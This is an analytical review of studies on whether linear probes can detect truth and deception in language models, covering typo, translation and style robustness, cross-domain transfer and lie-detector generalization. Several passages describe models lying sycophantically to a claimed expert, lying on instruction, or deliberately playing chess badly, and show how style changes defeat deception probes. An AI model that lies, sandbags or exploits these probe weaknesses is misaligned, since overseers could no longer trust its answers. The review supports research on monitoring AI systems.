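The paraphrasing instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) would suit a truth test well. They require every paraphrase to keep the original's truth conditions, add no facts, and leave the key name in the answer unchanged. Without the last rule, "Holland" could replace "the Netherlands", and the test would also measure whether the model recognizes both names. True and false statements should be reworded in the same ways, or the wording will indicate which statements are true.

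People then need to check the reworded statements. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) used GPT-4 to translate the TruthfulQA questions and answers, and three native speakers voted on each translation. On average, 96.4% of translations received at least two of the three votes, and the team corrected the errors. The same procedure works for paraphrases within one language.

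Drops in AUROC are easier to compare as shares of the margin above chance, which is 0.5. A fall from 0.96 to 0.73 loses half of that margin, and so does a fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Counting the statements that the probe classifies differently after rewording is also useful, because AUROC can stay the same even if the probe gets different statements wrong.

### Typos, "Yoda" word order and translation

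Haller and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with over 2,000 probes. They used ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, TruthfulQA, MMLU and the science questions in OpenBookQA. For the last three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers. They then changed the text automatically.

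| Change | Method |
|---|---|
| Typos | Insert, delete or replace 1 to 5 characters at random positions |
| Punctuation noise | Insert a stray symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| "Yoda" word order | Move parts of the sentence, as in "Much to learn, you still have." |
| Translation | Translate into French or Spanish with the NLLB-200 system |
| Negation | Negate the statement and reverse its label |

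Negation changes the meaning, so it is not really a rewording. The other changes are supposed to preserve it.

For each changed version of a dataset, Haller and colleagues trained new linear and non-linear probes on the last token's activations. Retrained probes test whether truth can be decoded from the activations, not whether a single direction represents it. Haller and colleagues also measured P(True). They chose each probe's layer using the original text and kept that layer for the changed versions, which could lower AUROC somewhat if another layer works better for text with typos.

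To compare different kinds of change on one scale, they measured how unusual each text was for the model. Their measure is perplexity, defined for a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N as

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short statement probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The perplexity is 4, the same as if every token had a probability of 1/4. If a typo reduces the third probability from 1/8 to 1/2,048, the perplexity rises to 16.

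Perplexity is used to estimate how little a text resembles the model's training data, which most developers don't publish. OLMo's training data is public, so Haller and colleagues could check this estimate by counting how often each sequence of six tokens in a text occurs in the training data. Across versions of Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of the average count was −0.69. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for these counts.

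Finally, they fitted a straight line through the AUROCs of all versions of a dataset, with average perplexity as the predictor. A slope β of 0 would mean that AUROC does not fall as the text becomes more unusual, and a steeper negative slope means that it falls faster. As mentioned earlier, Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Its non-linear probe started between 0.75 and 0.98 across the four datasets.

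| Model | Method | Azaria and Mitchell | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Non-linear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
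| Llama 3.1 70B | P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Linear probe | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Non-linear probe | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

All but one of the 96 slopes for the Llama and OLMo models are negative. The probes' slopes are much steeper for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one, but the slope for P(True) is usually flatter in the larger model. Haller and colleagues conclude that larger models may represent truth less robustly.

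Haller and colleagues also selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in a standard benchmark. Probes separated true from false statements better on this subset, but the slopes were similar, at −0.67 on the subset and −0.53 on all questions for the non-linear probe, and −0.67 and −0.59 for P(True). For typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order, AUROC fell further as perplexity rose. Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues infer that language models learn "shallow, non-robust knowledge representations".

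### Whether the knowledge itself is brittle

The results are good evidence that the activations at the last token contain less accessible information about truth when the text is damaged. Retraining rules out the possibility that the old direction no longer fits, and the failure of non-linear probes makes it less likely that the information is still there in a non-linear form. But the results don't establish that the model's knowledge is brittle, because a model could know a fact and still fail to recognize it in a damaged sentence.

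Random typos can remove the name that a statement is about or change its truth value. Replacing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but would keep the label "true". Restricting the test to questions the model answered correctly doesn't solve this problem, because the model answered them in their original wording. P(True) was computed on the changed text and also declined, as we would expect if the model had misread some of the statements. A direct check would be to have the model restate each changed sentence in normal English, and compare probe scores only on the sentences it restated correctly.

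Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural. They say that ordinary but less common phrasings would be a better test but are difficult to generate automatically. So the study provides little evidence of how probes perform on the kinds of rewording people actually do.

The slopes are also hard to interpret. The paper calls β "standardized", but in a regression with one predictor, dividing both variables by their standard deviations makes the slope equal to their correlation, which can't be below −1. The slopes of −1.76 and −5.30 must therefore be on some other scale, which the methods and appendix don't explain.

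The scale affects the comparison between model sizes. Suppose β is the AUROC lost per unit increase in perplexity, and the same typos reduce AUROC by 0.20 in both a small and a large model. If perplexity rises by 40 for the small model and by 10 for the large one, β is four times as large for the large model. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so this could explain some or all of the 70-billion-parameter model's apparent fragility. Comparing the AUROC each model loses from the same change would be fairer.

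The choice of questions also greatly affects the slope. The non-linear probe's slope of −1.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU comes from 11 subjects, while the slope of −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions comes from a wider set. The 11 subjects include three history subjects with very long questions and some of the steepest slopes.

A flat slope doesn't necessarily show that a probe is robust. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama from their comparison of sizes because its AUROC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. The same problem may affect Gemma 3 4B, whose linear probe has slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors of 0.00. If AUROC hardly moves under typos, punctuation noise and translation, the probe more likely never learned the task than learned it with perfect robustness.

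### Evidence from translation

Translation errors could explain part of the loss in French and Spanish, since Haller and colleagues describe no check by speakers of either language. However, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Truth Knows No Language* that machine translation is a viable way to extend truthfulness benchmarks to more languages. They had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish.

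A later study, *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), found that truth remains quite decodable in languages other than English. It tested eight chat models on the same 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. Outside English, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.823 for the models' own answers. The gap was largest in Arabic for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the answers scored 0.523 and the probe 0.871. Performance was still better in English, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute a little over half of the difference to weaker encoding of truth in the other languages.

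They prompt the model for a verdict and probe the token at which it gives one. A probe at that token might detect the answer the model is about to give, but this can't explain the Arabic result, because the model's Arabic answers were almost at chance. Asking for a verdict may also cause the model to work out something it wouldn't work out for a bare statement, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

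Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the activations for each language to line up with the English activations for the same claims. This raised the AUROC of the small Llama's Arabic answers from 0.523 to 0.841 without changing its weights. A rotation preserves all the distances between activations, so the improvement can't come from removing distracting information. The improvement suggests that the model encodes truth in Arabic, but along a direction that its output layers use little. If so, a probe trained on English could fail on Arabic while one retrained on Arabic succeeds, which would count against the one-direction claim but not against decodability.

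### Milder rewording

Small changes in wording may lower a probe's accuracy only slightly. For example, *Did you lie?* (2026) varied the follow-up question that its lie detector relies on. Changing "Did you lie in the last message" to a question about honesty or truthfulness, and retraining the probe, lowered median balanced accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79.

The largest reported failure on ordinary paraphrases is difficult to explain. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies apart. AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions, whether they were made with new words, new sentence structure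 or translation into another language and back.

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on how the questions are phrased, but the same probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU questions, whose wording differs from the original TruthfulQA questions far more than a paraphrase does. Wording alone therefore seems unlikely to have caused the failure, so it makes sense to check first how the paraphrased set was built. The probes also distinguish between two fine-tuned models, not between true and false statements, so even a real failure on paraphrases would be only indirect evidence about truth directions.

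### Deceptive answers in eight styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) changed the style of the models' answers instead of the wording of statements. Four Gemma 3 chat models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar trained linear probes on the last token of each answer to detect which instruction the model had received. Kumar then added a style request, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate", to both instructions and applied the same probes to the new answers.

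| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Mean over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Best style | 0.820 (formal) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.544 (pirate) |
| Worst style | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.429 (robotic) |

Kumar attributes the poor result at 27 billion parameters to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the superficial cues the probe had learned. He then trained new probes on plain answers plus four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four. Their mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. He concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

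This makes the benefit of varied training look larger than it was. The second experiment also included probes trained only on plain answers, and these did far better than the probes in the first experiment. For the largest model, the results on the four unseen styles were:

| Style | First experiment, plain training | Second experiment, plain training | Second experiment, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
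| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the difference between the first two columns to the change from layer 27 to layer 34. If that is right, changing the layer produced most of the recovery, and varied training added only about 0.06. The 4-billion-parameter model's mean rose similarly, from 0.78 to 0.92, which the paper doesn't explain. With plain training, the two models scored almost the same in the second experiment (0.916 and 0.921), so only the first experiment supports the claim that probes on larger models are more fragile.

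All of these scores are limited as measures of truth because an answer is labeled deceptive whenever the model was instructed to deceive, even if the answer is correct. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer and so may not be deceptive. The share could be higher, because the check only looks for an exact string. When the 4-billion-parameter model said that *South Pacific* is set in World War II, the check counted this as a successful lie because the answer key has "WWII".

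The probes detected the instruction to lie almost as well when the model had failed to lie. For the 27-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 1.000 for answers that passed the check as lies and 0.998 for those that did not. Kumar accepts that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, not whether the deception succeeded. The models also wrote new answers in each style, so the content could change along with the wording. A stricter test would rewrite the same true and false answers in all eight styles.

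The same probes transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. At 27 billion parameters, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role-play. On answers that contradict what the model appears to believe, its AUROC was 0.147, meaning it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Retraining on the source data at the layer that worked best for the target didn't help on average. However, that follow-up analysis gives an average starting AUROC of 0.602 for the 27-billion-parameter model, while the six transfer scores it is supposed to repeat average 0.418.

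Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, partly because probes restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. But that component is the direction along which activations vary most, which may not be the direction that best separates the classes. A linear probe on the full activations also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The failed transfers are better evidence against a direction shared by all three kinds of deception, although researchers disagree about how much they can infer about the model itself from such failures.

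## Testing on other subjects and other kinds of truth

A probe that still works when statements are reworded may depend on the subject of its training statements. Moving from cities to chemistry changes the subject, while moving to ethics or fiction also changes what makes a statement true. "The city of Paris is in France" is true because of a fact about the world, "A triangle has three sides" is true because of what a word means, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story. If the model represents all of these kinds of truth along one direction, a probe trained on any one kind should work on the others.

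### Reading a transfer matrix

To build a transfer matrix, we train one probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset. The AUROCs in this matrix are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Medicines | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Ethics | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The diagonal shows each probe's score on new statements from its own dataset. In the top row, the city probe does well on medicines but scores 0.58 on ethics, which is close to chance. A probe retrained on ethics scores 0.90 there, so truth is decodable in the ethics statements, but the city direction achieves only 0.08 of that 0.40 margin above chance. In the other direction, the ethics probe achieves 0.22 of a 0.49 margin on cities. Transfer need not be symmetric, because the two tests use different statements.

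Row averages can mislead because they include each probe's score on the dataset it was trained on. The ethics probe scores 0.90 on the hardest target only because it was trained on that dataset. A fair comparison of the city and ethics probes excludes both of their training datasets. That leaves only medicines, where the city probe scores 0.93 and the ethics probe scores 0.70.

A text-only classifier should be run on the same matrix. If it scores far below chance, Garg recommends reporting the raw probe score instead of placing that score between a floor and a ceiling.

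*Rift* (2026) tested probes that separate honest responses from lies about geography, science and history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another had an AUROC of 1.000 in all six pairings. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the probe trained on geography scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer. Such high scores in the earliest layers suggest that the probe used a cue that requires no recall of facts, such as the style of a lie. At most, the result shows that a change of subject alone does not necessarily hurt a probe.

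### Early results that disagreed

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA nearly failed on other datasets. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic probe was 82.3% accurate on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets. A mass-mean probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the eight other datasets.

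TruthfulQA is a poor source set because its wording partly gives away the answers. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off of zero rather than AUROC, so the cut-off could also explain some of the drop.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69.2% for the logistic probe and 70.5% for the mass-mean probe, while asking the model gave 64.8%. Training on more tasks generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Liu and colleagues see this as support for a universal boundary between true and false, but with about 30% of test examples misclassified, it is better evidence that varied training helps. Their probe also combined numbers from selected parts of many layers, so it does not correspond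 to one direction at one layer.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but not to or from the biology and mathematics datasets. The cosine between two probe directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.5 for most pairs. Probes tended to transfer better between datasets when their directions had a higher cosine (r = 0.59).

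These probes predict whether the model's own answers are correct, not whether statements are true. A probe can predict errors by detecting hard questions, and what makes a question hard varies by task. An arithmetic question may involve large numbers, while a general knowledge question may involve an obscure name. Poor transfer between error predictors is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction for the truth of statements.

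A newer study, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It computed mass-mean directions for right and wrong answers from about fifty questions per dataset. In each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it compared the directions for science questions (ARC-Challenge), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. No two had a cosine similarity above about 0.31. The paper concludes that models keep independent subspaces for different notions of a correct answer.

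Armstrong and colleagues' own transfer results make this doubtful. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the science direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate on biology than choosing the most probable answer. The biology direction itself did not improve accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement to MMLU's small, noisy calibration sets of 10 to 30 examples. The same noise could also explain the low cosine similarity.

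To see how, suppose that two estimated directions each consist of the same true direction, with length 1, plus random noise of length r. In thousands of dimensions, two random noise vectors are almost at right angles, so the cosine between the estimates is about

$$\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

With r = 2, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of only 0.2. A cosine of 0.3 is still far higher than unrelated directions would produce, because two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

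Some of the failures have causes other than noise. On HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a plausible continuation of a text, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points in three models. A plausible continuation isn't necessarily true, so there is no reason to expect a truth direction to work on this task.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model has some directions that separate true from false for every kind of truth, some for only one kind, and others in between. A probe trained on one kind may learn a mixture of these directions. Their main model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and their data cover five kinds of truth.

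| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong.", in reply to a description of an action |

Ying and colleagues count a fictional statement as true if it is true in the story, whereas Dies and colleagues put fictional statements in a separate group. Gemini-3-Pro wrote true claims of every kind except the ethical one, then turned them into false ones. Ying and colleagues probed the average activation over each claim, which they presented as the tested model's reply to "Please tell me a fact."

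They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophancy set, the model first answers a multiple-choice science question, for example with A. In a new conversation, a user who claims to be an expert says the answer is D. If the model now also answers D, the reply counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user says A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest answers. Some of these "lies" may be honest deference to an expert, since the model switched more often when it had been less confident. However, the results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model's first answer had been correct.

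In the expectation-inverted set, Azaria and Mitchell's statements follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements go against this request, so they count as lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. The definitional probe, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. Probes trained on the lies also transferred poorly. The sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

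With the expectation-inverted labels, every true statement counts as a lie, so a perfect probe for literal truth should have an AUROC of 0. A score of 0.55 therefore shows that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor honesty in the paper's sense. The probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Training on reversed labels should reverse a probe's scores on ordinary statements, so this probe had probably learned something about literal truth with the sign reversed.

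Negation may also explain some of the good transfer among the five kinds. Gemini's instructions for making false claims suggested adding "not" or "no", so these words are probably much more common in the false claims. A probe that detects "not" would then transfer between definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims without tracking truth. Transfer to and from the ethical set is harder to attribute to "not", because "This is not wrong" can be either true or false. A text-only classifier trained on each kind and tested on the others would show how much the wording contributes.

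Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. They trained probes on the four kinds other than ethics and tested them on sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base model to 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the probes were trained with stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't show whether either change causes the other or whether something else in post-training causes both.

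### What the angle between two probes means

For most pairs of datasets in this study, the ordinary cosine between the probe directions was near zero, whether or not the probes transferred. Ying and colleagues explain that activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this:

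$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.80, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The numerator becomes 100 × 1 − 1 × 9 = 91, and each square root in the denominator is √(100 + 9) = √109, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 91/109 = 0.83. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but it varies so little that they still rank most activations similarly.

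Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work, but part of the explanation is that the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on the target set and classifies it nearly perfectly, so its scores closely match the true labels. A transferred probe whose scores correlate with those scores will almost inevitably have a high AUROC. The measure therefore describes successful transfer more than it explains it. It also requires a probe trained on labelled target statements, so it can't predict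 transfer to a domain without labels.

The low ordinary cosines that Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues found do not show that a model represents truth separately for each task, although this is a common inference. The failed transfers are better evidence of differences between tasks, and measuring angles differently does not remove those failures.

### Why joint training can succeed without a shared direction

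Because their jointly trained probe succeeded, Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one dataset fail to find it. This is correct in the sense that they found one direction that works on all their datasets, but such a direction can exist even if the datasets have nothing in common.

Suppose that activations have three dimensions, and that the average true statement differs from the average false one by (1, 0, 0) for cities, (0, 1, 0) for ethics and (0, 0, 1) for sycophancy. These three directions are at right angles to each other. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would still score true statements 1 higher than false ones on average in every domain, because its weights are the sum of the three directions. A probe trained only on cities and ethics would have weights (1, 1, 0), which give an average difference of 0 on sycophancy, so it would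 perform at chance there.

A set of weights that gives the same positive difference in every domain exists if none of the differences is a combination of the others. This condition is easy to meet with ten datasets and 8,192 dimensions. The probe will then work well as long as other properties of the statements don't add too much noise to its scores.

The results of Azizian and colleagues are consistent with this. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes, and adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. When they left the target task out of the training data, performance dropped substantially. A combination of the other six directions did not perform as well as the target's own probe, even though it was fitted to the target's labels. A more flexible classifier with 16 small networks did no better on the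 missing task than a linear probe trained on the same six. So their conclusion that the different geometries are "irreconcilable" is too strong if it means that no single direction can work for all seven tasks, but better supported if it means that the other tasks are not enough to find the direction for a new one.

Ying and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which tests the probe on new examples from domains it was trained on. Their joint result therefore supports the claim that one direction can be used to decode truth across those ten datasets. It does not show how well the same probe would do on a dataset from outside that list.

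The transfer between individual kinds of truth is stronger evidence for a shared direction. The definitional probe was trained without any empirical claims, so training can't have added an empirical direction to its weights.

### Erasing and steering

To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each activation h with

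$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which contains nothing along v. Their procedure first trains a probe on all domains, removes its direction and repeats, which yields several general directions at right angles to each other. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. Next, it removes directions that only some domains share, and finally it trains probes on one domain at a time. Most of these last probes worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. (The paper gives different counts of removed directions in different places, so anyone repeating the procedure should check the code.)

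The final step shows that activations contain information specific to each domain that predicts its labels. But this information may not be about truth. A pattern in how Gemini wrote the false claims about fiction would produce the same result. The objection from the previous section also applies to the general directions, since each could be a sum of specific ones.

Another experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict one domain's labels while changing the activations as little as possible. Probes for that domain fell to chance accuracy, while new probes for the other domains still classified their own data perfectly. Some of these new probes transferred to certain domains and failed on others. If all the domains relied only on a single shared direction, removing it for one domain should have made truth undecodable in all. The selective failures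 support Ying and colleagues' view that groups of domains share some directions but not others.

They then tested whether the model uses the directions, this time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of the larger model. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Adding a domain-specific direction at layer 15 increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by 1.05. Adding the general direction reduced it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by 0.93.

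Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. They point out that their test favours domain-specific directions, because all the questions are factual while the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The effects are very small and mostly occur where the model already prefers the correct answer. Testing shifts of the same length along random directions would show whether 0.05 is larger than the effect of an arbitrary shift. For now, the use claim has little support for either type of direction.

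### Holding out whole domains

To estimate how a probe will do on an unfamiliar domain, we have to leave out every statement from one domain, train on the rest and test on the missing domain. We then repeat this for each domain in turn:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{AUROC}\big(\text{probe trained on all domains except } i,\ \text{tested on } i\big)$$

A probe can score much lower than in ordinary cross-validation when whole datasets are left out of its training data, even if it detects something other than truth. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the AUROC of a malicious-prompt detector fell from 0.996 to 0.912 under this test.

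How much data a test leaves out of training also matters. Liu and colleagues trained in three ways, always including the 41 datasets from other tasks, and tested on the same eight datasets each time.

| Training data also included | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| The target dataset and others from the same task | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| Only other datasets from the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
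| Nothing from the same task | 69.2% | 70.5% |

The logistic probe improves most when its training data includes examples from the dataset it is tested on. Adding examples from XSum, a set of news summaries, raised its accuracy on that dataset from 65.6% to 90.2%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many datasets that had only correct ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. The mass-mean probe hardly benefits from examples from the test dataset, and it transfers slightly better than the logistic probe when the training data leaves out the whole task.

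Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to answer whether a reply in a transcript was a lie. They trained on half of their types of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more types of lie in training did not help.

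How well a detector transferred in that study depended on superficial similarity between the cases. A detector trained on cases where a model falsely claimed to be unable to draw with text characters worked well on cases where a model deliberately played chess badly. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. But a second round of checking changed about a quarter of the labels, so some of the failures may reflect disagreement about what counts as a lie. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so these results are weak evidence about what its activations encoded before fine-tuning.

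A tester can avoid several problems when choosing what to leave out:

- Datasets made in the same way belong together. Leaving out only the fictional claims of Ying and colleagues would not remove the "not" confounder, because Gemini made the false definitional, empirical and logical claims with the same instructions.
- Like any target set, the held-out domain must play no part in choosing the layer. Ying and colleagues chose theirs by average transfer among the five kinds of truth, which slightly favours those results but not the results on lies.
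- The results should list every domain separately. Four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.55 average 0.87, which hides the failure.
- Extra statements make each score more precise but do not add domains. With five kinds of truth, there are only five tests of how a probe handles a new kind, whether each contains a hundred statements or ten thousand.

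## Testing under other instructions, personas and conversations

We can also keep the statement the same and change the text before it. For example, a model might process "The Earth travels around the Sun" after a request to play a medieval astronomer, after a document that denies it, or after a conversation in which the model itself has denied it. The statement is true in every case, so if the probe's score changes, the probe may be tracking truth by some standard other than the facts.

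A probe could follow any of four standards: the facts, the model's usual view (the answer it gives as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie), the claims in the prompt, and the beliefs of the character the model is playing. These agree on most test data. Suppose a small town is in Chile, but the model usually places it in Peru. A document in the prompt places it in Bolivia, and the model is playing a character who believes it is in Ecuador. If we use the probe to score a statement for each location, the highest score suggests which standard the probe follows. A probe meant to detect lies should favour Peru, and one meant to detect errors should favour Chile, so the tester has to choose a standard before calling any result a failure.

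### Premises before a statement

Some shifts in a probe's score between contexts are correct. Nobody can judge whether "The children are wet" is true on its own, but after "Four children are playing in some water" it is probably true. A probe that scores the hypothesis H higher after the premise Q may be estimating P(H | Q) instead of P(H).

Schouten and colleagues tried to separate such reasoning from error. One of their datasets, SNLI, describes pictures that aren't given to the model. The other, EntailmentBank, covers school science, where the model may have learned the answer in training. They labeled each sentence in their prompts "correct" or "incorrect", so they could affirm or negate the same premise. They also replaced premises with unrelated ones or random characters.

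An affirmed premise should raise the score of a hypothesis that follows from it and lower the score of one that it contradicts. Unrelated premises and random characters should not change the score. The effect of a negated premise should depend on whether the model follows the prompt or relies on what it learned in training. If it follows the prompt, the negated premise should no longer support the hypothesis. If it relies on its training, the word "incorrect" should make no difference, since New York is in the northern hemisphere regardless of the prompt. Both behaviours are consistent, but a probe cannot show both at once.

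To measure the clear errors, Schouten and colleagues compared the effect of irrelevant text with the effect of the real premise:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|p(H \text{ after irrelevant text}) - p(H)|}{|p(H \text{ after the premise}) - p(H)|}$$

If the premise raises a score from 0.50 to 0.80 and random characters raise it to 0.65, the error is 0.5. The table shows results for logistic probes on Llama2-7b, each at its most accurate layer.

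| Dataset | Premises in training | Hypothesis follows: premise affirmed / negated | Hypothesis contradicted: premise affirmed / negated | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.92 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | No | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
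| SNLI | Yes | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

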